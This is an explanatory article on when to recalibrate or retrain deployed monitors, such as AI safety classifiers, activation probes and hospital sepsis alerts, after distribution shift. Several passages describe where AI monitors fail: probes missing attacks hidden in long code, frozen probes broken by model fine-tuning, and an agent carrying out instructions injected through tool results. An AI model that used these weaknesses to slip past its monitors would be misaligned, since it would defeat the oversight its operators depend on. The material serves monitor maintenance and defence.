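# When to recalibrate a deployed AI monitor and when to retrain it after distribution shift

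## Monitors, scores and distribution shift

An AI monitor is a deployed classifier that scores each case and flags those whose score reaches a threshold. AI companies run monitors on their language models' traffic to find, for example, requests for help with a cyberattack. Hospitals run them on patient records to find people who may be falling seriously ill. Developers build a monitor on data from one time and place, and its owner then uses it on other data. A distribution shift is a change between the first data and the second, such as a change in the users, attacks, patients or underlying AI model. It can make the scores wrong.

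Owners often notice distribution shift when the number of alerts changes. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused an automated warning for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports alert counts for the same software across four health systems. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The study did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct.

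After distribution shift, a monitor's owner can move the threshold, recalibrate or retrain. Moving the threshold changes one number. Recalibration corrects the probabilities without changing how cases are ranked, and usually needs some recent cases with known outcomes. Retraining re-estimates the weights that produce the ranking, and needs more labelled data and a new round of testing. Moving the threshold or recalibrating achieves little if the monitor no longer ranks cases well, but retraining may be wasted effort if it still does.

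### What a monitor computes

A text safety classifier takes the words of a conversation as input. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, for example, are language models trained to detect whether a prompt or reply breaks a safety policy. Such a classifier can output a probability of harm, and the operator sets the threshold at which the system blocks the reply or calls in a reviewer.

An activation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) as it processes text. The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already produced these numbers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for cyberattack requests in prompts to Google's language model. The simplest one multiplies the activations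 at each token by a fixed set of weights, averages the results over the whole prompt and adds a constant. A logistic function converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1, and the system flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. The Google team chose the threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. They also tested general-purpose Gemini models with a written instruction to classify the prompt. These models return a verdict directly, so there is no threshold to adjust.

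The hospital sepsis alert comes from Epic, which makes patient-record software. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the alert's second version, which combines 66 variables in a large set of decision trees and produces a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis. Epic recommended 25 as a threshold for first evaluations, and each health system then picks its own.

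### Ranking, probabilities and thresholds

Many of the statistical methods for repairing a monitor use log-odds instead of probabilities. If p is the probability that a case is positive (harmful, or septic), the odds are p / (1 − p) and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2, 10% about −2.2 and 1% about −4.6. A linear probe computes a sum, then applies the logistic function to turn it into a probability. That sum is a log-odds, and changing its constant term shifts every case's log-odds by the same amount.

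Two rates describe what happens at a given threshold. The true-positive rate, which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that it flags, or one minus what clinicians call specificity. Together they make up the monitor's operating point. Neither gives the chance that a particular flag is right, which is the positive predictive value and depends also on prevalence, the share of all cases that are positive:

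positive predictive value = (true-positive rate × prevalence) / (true-positive rate × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

At a threshold of 25, Tuttle and colleagues found a true-positive rate of 62% and a false-positive rate of 12.4% among hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The formula gives a positive predictive value of about 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. Because so few stays involved sepsis, even a modest false-positive rate produces more false alerts than true ones.

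The usual summary of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clinical researchers also call it the c-statistic and call the property it measures discrimination.

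AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The model's AUROC is 0.91, and doctors often recommend more extensive surgery when the estimated probability is at least 10%. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but no estimate could then exceed 1%, so no woman would reach the threshold for that surgery.

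This division would destroy calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among cases with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should turn out positive. Statisticians commonly summarise departures from calibration with two numbers on the log-odds scale. The calibration intercept is the constant that one must add to the log-odds to make the average predicted risk match the observed rate. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means that the model overestimates risk. The calibration slope is the factor by which one must multiply the log-odds to correct their spread, and its ideal value is 1. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, predictions of 10% and 90% should have been 25% and 75%. The model put the cases in the right order, but its predictions were too extreme.

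Two models that rank people about equally well can select very different numbers of them at a fixed threshold if one is miscalibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a test of two formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease on two million British patients. The first had an AUROC of 0.771 and the second 0.776. At the customary 20% threshold, the first selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and the second selected 206. The second formula overestimated risk, which made it the worse guide to treatment despite its slightly higher AUROC.

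The 20% and 10% thresholds in these examples come from weighing the harm of false positives against the harm of missed cases. A surgeon who operates at a 10% risk accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer found, but that reasoning holds only if about 10% of patients given a 10% risk have cancer. For many AI monitors, the developer instead collects benign cases and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% or 5% of them exceed. The scores then don't have to be probabilities, but benign cases in deployment must score like those in the sample.

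Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested thresholds of this kind on a language-model agent that met malicious instructions hidden in tool results. The probe had to predict whether the agent would carry out those instructions. One version reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out. For two related monitors, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0%. The test was small, with fewer positive cases than the minimum of 40 Gao had set beforehand, so the exact figures deserve little weight. A simple example shows how a monitor can have a high AUROC and still detect nothing at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose that 6% of benign cases score above every harmful case and the other 94% score below every harmful case. The AUROC is then 0.94, but any threshold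 that holds false alarms to 5% detects no harmful cases.

Both rates also depend on what the owner counts as a case. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless attempts and a task involves ten independent attempts, Gao calculates that 40% of harmless tasks will set it off at least once. For the sepsis alert, Tuttle and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.86 when they used the highest relevant score from each hospital stay, but 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour. If an owner compares launch figures counted one way with current figures counted the other way, the monitor's performance can appear to have declined when only the counting has changed.

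### Kinds of shift

A monitor's environment is the joint distribution of the input x and the true label y, which is positive or negative. One can split this distribution either into how common each label is and what the inputs look like within each label, or into how common each input is and how likely a positive label is given that input. The standard kinds of shift, which machine-learning papers call prior probability shift (or label shift), covariate shift and concept shift, each change one of these parts. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) connects these terms with the older clinical vocabulary.

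In a **prevalence shift**, the share of positives changes but each class looks the same. For example, heart attacks are more common among people with chest pain at a cardiac centre than at a family doctor's surgery, though a heart attack may produce the same signs in both places. The true-positive and false-positive rates at a fixed threshold stay the same because each is calculated within a single class, and the AUROC also stays the same. Predicted probabilities become wrong on average, and the positive predictive value changes. If sepsis rose from 3.3% to 10% of stays at the operating point above, the share of patients flagged would rise from about 14% to 17%, and the share of flags that were right would rise from 14.5% to about 36%.

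In a **case-mix shift**, the inputs change but the chance of a positive given the input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when brightness and contrast differ but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that a model stays calibrated through such a shift if it gives the correct probability for every possible input. Its AUROC can still rise or fall, because positives and negatives may be easier or harder to tell apart among the new cases.

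Real monitors seldom meet that condition on inputs unlike their training data. Kramár's team trained probes on short prompts and then tested them on harmful requests embedded in very long stretches of code. The simple averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, since a few suspicious tokens hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands. Its false-positive rate on long harmless prompts was only 0.5%, so an owner watching the number of alarms would not have noticed a problem.

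Van Amsterdam uses "case-mix" more broadly, for a change in whichever variable is the cause. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so a case-mix change in this sense is a change in prevalence. Changes in case-mix and in prevalence need separate names here because they affect a monitor differently.

**Concept shift** is a change in the probability that a given input is positive. EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying after heart surgery, came to predict more than twice the mortality that hospitals observed, in part because care had improved and patients with the same risk factors had become less likely to die. For a safety classifier, concept shift occurs when a revised policy forbids a kind of request that the old one allowed, so the same text now has a different correct label.

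Real shifts tend to mix these kinds. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that in the spring of 2020 hospitals cancelled planned operations, which left a sicker population on the wards, and that COVID-19 itself did not fit procedures designed around bacterial sepsis. The jump in alerts from 9% to 21% could reflect a change in prevalence, in case mix or in the meaning of the score, and the alert count is not enough to distinguish them.

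Activation probes are also affected by changes to the language model itself, which have no close counterpart in the other two cases. A company may fine-tune the model, compress it to save memory or replace it with a new version while the probe stays frozen. Even if the prompts and correct labels stay the same, the updated model produces different activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, contrasts probes, which depend on how one version of a model represents its input, with text classifiers, which use only prompts and outputs and so transfer more easily between models. In Duan's tests, fine-tuning often damaged frozen probes, but compression rarely did. Smaller disturbances matter less. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that changes in batch size and numerical precision flipped some individual verdicts but left the probe's ranking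 intact.

### Why the repairs come from clinical statistics

Medicine has long had to deal with these problems because doctors use risk formulas for years on patients who differ in age, illness and treatment from those at the few hospitals where the formulas were fitted. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that performance should therefore be expected to vary between places and over time, and they report that calibration is typically more vulnerable than discrimination. Where that pattern holds, much of the old model remains useful. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, prefer updating to starting again because a new model discards the data and effort behind the old one. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024), in *Perioperative risk scores*,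 summarize the available repairs, which range from re-estimating a single intercept to refitting every coefficient.

Hospitals eventually learn what happened to many of their patients. Statisticians can check predictions against outcomes from registries, audits and electronic records, although routine records have more gaps and errors than research data. The owner of an AI monitor may not have such outcome data. According to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), the cost of collecting and validating new labels may be prohibitive when the data and the monitored model change together.

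## The levels of repair, from the intercept to a new model

Clinical statisticians order the repairs to a risk formula by how many of its parameters they re-estimate. In *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models* (2004), Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues compared several repairs to a formula for the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. The formula came from a study of 3,339 patients, and they updated it with samples of 200 to 10,000 patients from another study. Another early source is *Updating methods improved the performance of a clinical prediction model* (2008), by Janssen and colleagues.

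Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, write the main levels as changes to one equation and propose tests for choosing among them. The old model computes the log-odds

Z0 = α + β1x1 + β2x2 + … + βpxp

from p inputs x, with a weight β for each input and an intercept α.

### Repairs that keep the old weights

The lowest level is to keep the model as it is. This requires no new estimates, so it adds no new estimation error. When there are few recent cases, the unchanged model can predict better than an extensively updated one.

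The next level adds a constant to every case's log-odds:

Z1 = a + Z0

The statistician fits a logistic regression to recent cases with known outcomes and enters Z0 as an offset, a term whose coefficient stays at 1, so the fit estimates only a. The fitted a makes the predicted probabilities add up to the number of positive cases, so a is the calibration intercept. Vergouwe's team used this repair on a formula that estimates whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. Its developers had fitted it to hospital patients, 20% of whom had indolent cancer. Among 278 men whose cancers were found through screening, the share was 49%, and the formula's estimates were far too low. The fitted a was 2.58, which multiplies every man's odds of indolent cancer by about 13. The seven weights stayed the same, and the spread of the predictions was already about right, with a calibration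 slope of 1.01.

A second number corrects the spread:

Z2 = a + bZ0

This is an ordinary logistic regression with Z0 as its only input. The calibration slope, b, multiplies all the old weights by the same factor. Vergouwe and colleagues recalibrated a formula that predicts death within six months of a brain injury and had been fitted to patients in drug trials. In a European survey of 822 patients, the slope was 1.25, so the weight for each ten years of age rose from 0.28 to 0.35 and the other weights grew in proportion. Mortality was 34% in the survey and 24% in the trials, but the added intercept was only −0.01 because the formula's inputs already accounted for the higher risk.

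### Why recalibration cannot repair a bad ranking

AUROC depends only on how each positive case ranks against each negative one. Suppose a positive case has score s, a negative case has score t, and g is any strictly increasing function. Then g(s) > g(t) exactly when s > t, and g(s) = g(t) exactly when s = t. Applying g to every score therefore leaves the AUROC unchanged.

Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive b, keeps the scores in the same order, so neither Z1 nor Z2 with a positive slope can improve a ranking. With b = 0, every case gets the same score and the AUROC is 0.5. A negative b reverses the order and turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. But a negative fitted slope means that higher scores now go with lower risk, and the monitor's owner should find out why before relying on the reversed score.

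The argument applies to every operating point as well as to the AUROC. Flagging cases with s at or above a cut-off c selects the same cases as flagging those with g(s) at or above g(c). Recalibration can therefore move a monitor along its existing curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, but it cannot raise the curve.

A small example shows the difference between these repairs and a refit. An old model computes Z0 = −3 + x1 + 2x2 from two inputs. Case A, which is positive, has x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, and case B, which is negative, has x1 = 0 and x2 = 1.2.

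| Repair | Formula | Log-odds of A | Log-odds of B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Z0 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 27% | 35% |
| New intercept | 0.5 + Z0 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 38% | 48% |
| New intercept and slope | 0.5 + 0.8Z0 | −0.3 | 0.02 | 43% | 50% |
| Refitted weights | −3 + 1.5x1 + 1.0x2 | 0.0 | −1.8 | 50% | 14% |

The old model scores B 0.4 higher than A. A new intercept doesn't change that gap, and the slope of 0.8 narrows it to 0.32, so B stays ahead. Refitting the weights gives x1 more weight and x2 less, which puts A ahead by 1.8 regardless of the intercept.

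The proof assumes that the same function applies to every case. If an owner fits separate intercepts for English and Hindi prompts, the ranking within each language stays the same, but a Hindi prompt can move above an English one. This can raise the AUROC on the combined traffic.

*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues, 2017) shows that recalibration can change discrimination when a model predicts three or more outcomes rather than two. Consider a monitor that sorts requests into harmless, cyberattack and fraud. One request is equally likely to be harmless or a cyberattack and has no chance of being fraud, so its probability of cyberattack is 50%. Another has odds of 1.5 for cyberattack and 1 for fraud, each against harmless, so its probability of cyberattack is 1.5 / 3.5, or 43%. If recalibration cuts the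 odds of fraud to a tenth, the second request's probability of cyberattack rises to 1.5 / 2.6, or 58%, which is above the first request's 50%. A full intercept-and-slope correction for k outcomes also has to estimate k(k − 1) parameters, which is two for two outcomes and six for three.

### Repairs that change the weights

Refitting estimates all the weights again on the same inputs:

Z3 = a + b1x1 + b2x2 + … + bpxp

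Refitting the model means estimating all p weights and the intercept by ordinary logistic regression on the new cases. This can change the ranking, but not always for the better. In the brain-injury example it raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.85. In the prostate example the AUROC stayed at 0.75, although one weight moved from −0.05 to −1.74. The refitted prostate formula also gave predictions that were too extreme. Vergouwe's team used resampling to estimate its calibration slope on further patients and got 0.86, or 0.76 when they refitted on only the first 100 men. This is overfitting. With few cases, a flexible model fits chance patterns in the sample that won't hold for new patients.

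There are intermediate steps between recalibrating and refitting everything. Martin, Mamas and colleagues (2017), in *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models*, write a revised model as

Z = a + bZ0 + δ1x1 + … + δpxp

so that the new weight on input i is bβi + δi. If every δ is zero, this is plain recalibration. An owner can free only the few δ's that a statistical test or an expert picks out. Another option is to free them all and penalise large values, a technique known as shrinkage. The weights then stay near their recalibrated values unless the new data give good reason to move them. Steyerberg's team found the simpler updates preferable, and advised attempting larger revisions only with relatively large samples and with shrinkage.

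Extending the model means adding new inputs, each with its own weight. In *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings*, Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2012) used data on 1,847 patients to update a formula for predicting nausea and vomiting after surgery. They redefined one predictor, re-estimated the weight of another and added a new one. Only a new input can distinguish two cases that match on every old input, because any reweighting of the old inputs still gives both cases the same score.

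That new input can be the score of another existing model. Martin and colleagues simulated five old models and a new population in which a quarter of people had the outcome. With 200 new patients, and predictors that worked the same way in each population, a weighted sum of the five old log-odds reached an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.677 for revising individual models. The weighted sum required estimating only six numbers, one weight per model and an intercept.

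The last level is to build a new model, choosing the inputs and the form of the equation afresh. Su, Jaki and colleagues point out in *A review of statistical updating methods for clinical prediction models* that a full refit already keeps only the old model's list of inputs. The largest loss of old information therefore comes in moving from recalibration to a full refit, and building a new model discards little more.

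### The same repairs on a monitor

The simplest repair of a monitor is to reset its threshold, which has the same effect on flags as a new intercept. Flagging a case when a + Z0 is at least t is the same as flagging it when Z0 is at least t − a. But resetting the threshold leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a change in traffic adds 1 to every case's log-odds while the true risks stay the same. Moving the threshold from 50% to 73% restores the old flags, but the monitor still gives 73% to a case whose true chance of being harmful is 50%. This error is harmless if only the flag is used, but it matters if reviewers work through cases in order of expected harm, if the owner derives the threshold from the costs of errors, or if another system combines the probability with other evidence.

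*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests a classifier of malicious prompts on datasets left out of its training. It measures success by F1, which is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of the number of flags and the number of malicious prompts. The usual threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 of 0.793, and the best threshold, 0.01, gave 0.848. If the scores had been calibrated probabilities, the best threshold would have been about 0.42, half the best F1. This is because flagging one more prompt with probability p of being malicious adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. Moving the threshold to 0.01 improved the decisions, but the scores were still far from true probabilities.

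An owner must also decide which rate to restore. The alarm rate, or share of all traffic flagged, rises when attacks become more common. A monitor with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 1.8% of traffic when attacks make up 1% of it, and 5% when they make up 5%. Raising the threshold until the alarm rate returns to 1.8% would then miss at least 64% of attacks, even if every remaining flag were correct.

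The safer target is the false-positive rate, which the owner can set from benign cases alone. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds this way for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a language model's safety training. A linear probe on Meta's Llama-2 model, with its threshold set to flag 5% of benign prompts from a curated set of instructions, flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts controlled false positives better, but it also revealed that the detectors mostly missed some kinds of attack. *Beyond AUROC* calls this step recalibration, although it changes only the threshold.

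Correcting the probabilities requires a map from old scores to new ones. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the score as its only input. If the score is a log-odds, this is Z2. If the score is a probability between 0 and 1, the map has a different shape but still preserves the ranking when the slope is positive. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one number T, so it is Z2 with a = 0 and b = 1/T. It makes predictions more or less extreme but leaves a prediction of 50% unchanged, so it cannot correct a monitor that consistently overestimates risk.

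Isotonic regression drops the assumption of a fixed shape. It fits the non-decreasing step function that best matches the observed outcomes. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a guide to checking and correcting the scores that Meta uses in place of slow or costly measurements, notes that this flexibility requires a larger labelled sample. All scores on one step receive the same probability, which creates ties that can shift the AUROC slightly, but a lower-scoring case never ranks above a higher-scoring one. For poor discrimination, Darmon's team lists no correction of the scores and recommends retraining or replacing the model.

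Refitting an activation probe is a direct counterpart of Z3, with activations as the inputs. So is refitting the last layer of a text classifier, which turns the classifier's internal representation into a score. The clinical formulas above have seven or eight weights, but a probe can have thousands, so developers usually fit probes with a penalty that pulls large weights towards zero. Tehabsim's team trained theirs this way on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. When new labels are scarce, pulling the weights towards the recalibrated old weights instead, as in clinical practice, would preserve more of the old probe.

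*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a repair that resembles the formula with δ's. It leaves a safety classifier unchanged and trains a small additional layer on the classifier's internal representations. The layer estimates the probability that each verdict disagrees with the owner's policy, and the system corrects the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Because the correction depends on more than the old score, it can change which of two cases counts as harmful. In tests on three classifiers and two datasets, it caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that a classifier had missed. When traffic changes, the owner first updates the small layer, and fine-tunes the classifier only if the update doesn't work within a set number of labels.

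Fine-tuning continues training the whole classifier on new examples, so it changes the internal representation as well as the final layer. It is closest to the clinical level of building a new model, but it starts from the old weights and can keep much of what they encode. In the counterpart to extension, the owner gives the monitor new inputs, such as earlier messages in the conversation or the results of an agent's tool calls.

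### Where realignment fits

The clinical levels all change how a model uses its inputs, whereas realignment changes the inputs themselves. It applies when a company updates the language model whose activations a probe takes as input. The probe's owner can run a set of unlabelled prompts through both versions of the language model and fit a map from the new activations to the old ones. The owner then applies the probe, with its old weights, to the mapped activations.

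If h is the vector of new activations and the map is Mh + c, where M is a matrix and c a vector, the unchanged probe computes

α + β·(Mh + c) = (α + β·c) + (Mᵀβ)·h

The right-hand side is a probe with a new intercept and new weights on the new activations. Realignment can therefore restore a ranking, which recalibration cannot, and it needs no labels because the fit compares only activations. It does not help if the correct labels have changed, because it is designed only to reproduce the old probe's outputs.

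Medicine has no real equivalent of realignment because a clinical formula uses named quantities, such as age, that mean the same thing at every hospital. The closest case is a laboratory that starts to report a blood test in different units, but the conversion factor is known in advance. Duan orders the repairs from least to most effort: realignment, recalibrating the scores, fitting a small new classifier with a few labels, and full retraining. Realignment should work because probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still present in the activations, though in a different direction.

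### What each repair costs

| Repair of a monitor | Clinical level | Recent labels | Computing | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold re-set | New intercept, for flags only | Benign cases | Sorting stored scores | False-positive and true-positive rates |
| Realignment | None | None | Running prompts through both model versions | Ranking and both rates |
| Platt or temperature scaling | Intercept and slope, or slope alone | Tens to hundreds, from both classes | A small fit to stored scores | Calibration, and both rates if flags change |
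| Isotonic regression | A more flexible recalibration | More than Platt scaling | A small fit to stored scores | Calibration, and both rates if flags change |
| Refitting a probe or last layer | Refit of all weights | Hundreds to thousands | A fit to stored activations | Everything, for each kind of attack |
| Adding inputs | Extension | As for a refit, with the new input recorded | The refit, plus extra work on every future case | Everything, as for a new model |
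| Fine-tuning the classifier | Nearest to a new model | Usually more than a refit | Training the whole classifier | Everything, for each kind of attack |

Where attacks are rare, safe cases are easy to collect because a random sample of traffic is mostly safe. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) bounds the false-positive rate for thresholds set on safe cases alone. With m cases and a target rate q, the true false-positive rate is at most q + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m) with probability 1 − δ. For a 5% target, 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the limit is 9.3%. The formula is cautious because it holds for any distribution of scores; the typical error at that sample size is about 0.7 percentage points. The bound depends on future safe cases resembling the sample, and it does not limit how many unsafe cases the monitor misses.

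Recalibration needs positive cases as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) puts the requirement at 50 to 200 labelled examples, and cites work by Li and Yang in which 50 recovered most of the lost calibration. But 35% of the cases in its worked example are positive. If 1% of traffic is harmful, 200 random cases contain about two positives. The standard error of a new intercept is at least one divided by the square root of the number of positives, so with two positives the corrected odds could easily be wrong by a factor of four. With 100, the corresponding factor is about 1.2.

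Labelling cases the monitor already flagged finds positives faster, but it distorts the intercept unless the owner corrects for the selection. Darmon's team describes a scam classifier at Meta whose labelled examples came from a review queue. About a third of those examples were scams, compared with an estimated 3% of all accounts after reweighting.

The more weights a repair re-estimates, the more data it needs. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* calculates that a new model with only seven predictors needs at least 752 patients, including 53 who died. Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality*, calculated that updating one pneumonia formula in Kenya needed at least 1,619 children. They only recalibrated the formula, but their calculation counted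 all its original parameters, so the figure is closer to what a refit would need. Even with enough data, retraining on recent patients may do no better than recalibration, as *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns.

Renewed validation can take more work than the repair. Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues (2005), in *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies*, recommend at least 100 positive and 100 negative cases for testing a model on new data. At a prevalence of 1%, that means labelling about 10,000 random cases, none of which can have been used in the repair. After recalibration, an owner who has already measured the ranking on recent traffic need not measure it again. After a refit, the ranking must be checked again for every kind of case. Tehabsim's team changed the examples of attacks that some detectors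 used as a reference, and found that better detection of one kind of attack could come with worse detection of others. Ogero's team chose not to add predictors because the result would have been close to a new model and would have needed another external validation.

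## Which shifts each repair can undo

A repair works when it changes what the shift changed. Adding a constant fully undoes a prevalence shift, and a case-mix shift may need no repair. A concept shift can require anything from a new intercept to a new model, and the owner needs new labels to tell which.

### Correcting for a new prevalence

Bayes' rule splits the log-odds that a case with input x is positive into two terms:

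log-odds = ln[p(x | positive) / p(x | negative)] + logit(π)

Here π is the prevalence, and logit(π) means ln[π / (1 − π)]. The first term compares how often each class produces this input. In a prevalence shift each class looks the same as before, so only the second term changes. If the prevalence moves from π to π′, the exact repair is to add one constant to every case's log-odds:

logit(π′) − logit(π)

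Suppose attacks rise from 1% of traffic to 5%. The constant is −2.944 − (−4.595) = 1.65, which multiplies every case's odds by 5.2. A case with a score of 10% has odds of 0.111, which rise to 0.579, a probability of about 37%. An owner who wants to flag every case that is more likely harmful than not should now flag cases with old scores above about 16%.

The old prevalence in this formula is the prevalence at which the scores were calibrated, which may never have occurred in deployment. Tehabsim's team trained their probe on equal numbers of benign and malicious prompts, so its π is 50%. If 1% of real traffic is malicious and each class looks as it did in training, the correction is −4.6, and a prompt that scores 90% has about an 8% probability of being malicious.

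The prevalence correction is the intercept repair with a calculated constant instead of a fitted one. Comparing the two constants shows whether prevalence alone explains a shift. In the prostate example, the rise in indolent cancers from 20% to 49% gives a calculated constant of 1.35. The fitted constant was 2.58, so the screened men must have differed in some other way too. In the brain-injury example, the rise in mortality gives a calculated constant of 0.49, but the fitted intercept was close to zero because the model's inputs already captured the rise in risk. Applying the prevalence correction would have multiplied every patient's predicted odds of death by 1.6 unnecessarily.

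### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

The owner of an AI monitor seldom knows the new prevalence. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate it from the share of unlabelled cases that a classifier flags. With two classes, that share is

share flagged = true-positive rate × π′ + false-positive rate × (1 − π′)

The owner measures both rates on old labelled data, counts the flags in new traffic and solves for π′:

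π′ = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

If a monitor with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% now flags 4.95% of traffic, the estimated share of attacks is (4.95 − 1) / (80 − 1), or 5%. With 10,000 unlabelled cases, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. The scores don't need to be calibrated, but the two rates must differ from each other and must still hold in the new traffic. When attacks are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate has a large effect on the estimate. If attacks make up 1% of traffic and the false-positive rate is really 1.5% rather than 1%, the estimate is 1.6%.

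Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate the new prevalence from the probabilities themselves. Their method starts with the old prevalence as a guess and applies the prevalence correction to every unlabelled case. The average of the corrected probabilities becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the guess settles. If the monitor above reported only "flagged" or "not flagged", the successive guesses would be 1%, 2.4%, 3.8%, 4.5% and 4.8%, approaching 5%. This is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with missing data. The method makes fuller use of the scores than a count of flags does, but it requires calibrated old probabilities as well as unchanged classes.

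*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) supports the requirement to calibrate before running EM. In its tests on text classification, most systems had their lowest calibration error under a prevalence shift when EM was run after a version of temperature scaling that also corrects a constant bias in each class.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested EM on language-model judges, which estimate the probability that another model's answer is correct. They scored the judges with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. In a simulated pure prevalence shift, Platt scaling fitted on the old data scored 0.233. Adding EM lowered this to 0.214, and using the true class proportions instead lowered it to 0.173, so EM achieved about a third of the possible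 gain.

EM made the probabilities worse on average when the task really changed, such as from maths problems to summaries. Across 448 such transfers, it raised the Brier score by an average of 0.023 compared with the raw probabilities and made about half of the transfers worse. Temperature scaling fitted to just 16 labelled cases from the new task lowered the Brier score by an average of 0.171 and made only 9% of transfers worse. Each task had only 40 cases, so individual results are noisy, but the difference between the averages is large. These task changes were not prevalence shifts, and EM has no way to detect that.

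### When case mix matters

Van Amsterdam proved that a model that gives the correct probability for every possible input stays calibrated through a case-mix shift. Each case it scores at 10% has a 10% chance of being positive, however common each input becomes. The owner may still want to move the threshold, because the share of cases above it can change.

A misspecified model does not have this protection. Suppose a monitor ignores prompt length and assigns a 10% chance of harm to every request of a certain kind, when 5% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones are harmful. If 80% of these requests are short, the average is 10% and the monitor looks calibrated. If the share of long requests grows to 60%, the average rises to 20%, although the chance of harm at each length has not changed. Recalibration can raise the monitor's estimate to 20%, but that is still too high for short requests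 and too low for long ones. A repair that gives length its own weight would be right for any mix of the two.

Old labels remain useful here because the relation between input and outcome still holds. The owner can weight each old labelled case by the new share of its kind of input divided by the old share. In the example, long requests get a weight of 60/20 = 3 and short ones 40/80 = 0.5, which makes the weighted rate of harm among the old cases 20%, the same as in the new traffic. Afrin and Shihab prove that, with exact weights, the weighted average loss over the old cases equals the average loss over the new ones. The owner can therefore recalibrate or retrain the monitor for the new traffic without labelling any of it.

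In one of their simulations, Platt scaling could not fit the relation between score and correctness, and most cases moved from high scores to low ones. Weighting cut the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, which was as good as using the true weights. When the shift was mild and Platt scaling could fit the relation, weighting made almost no difference.

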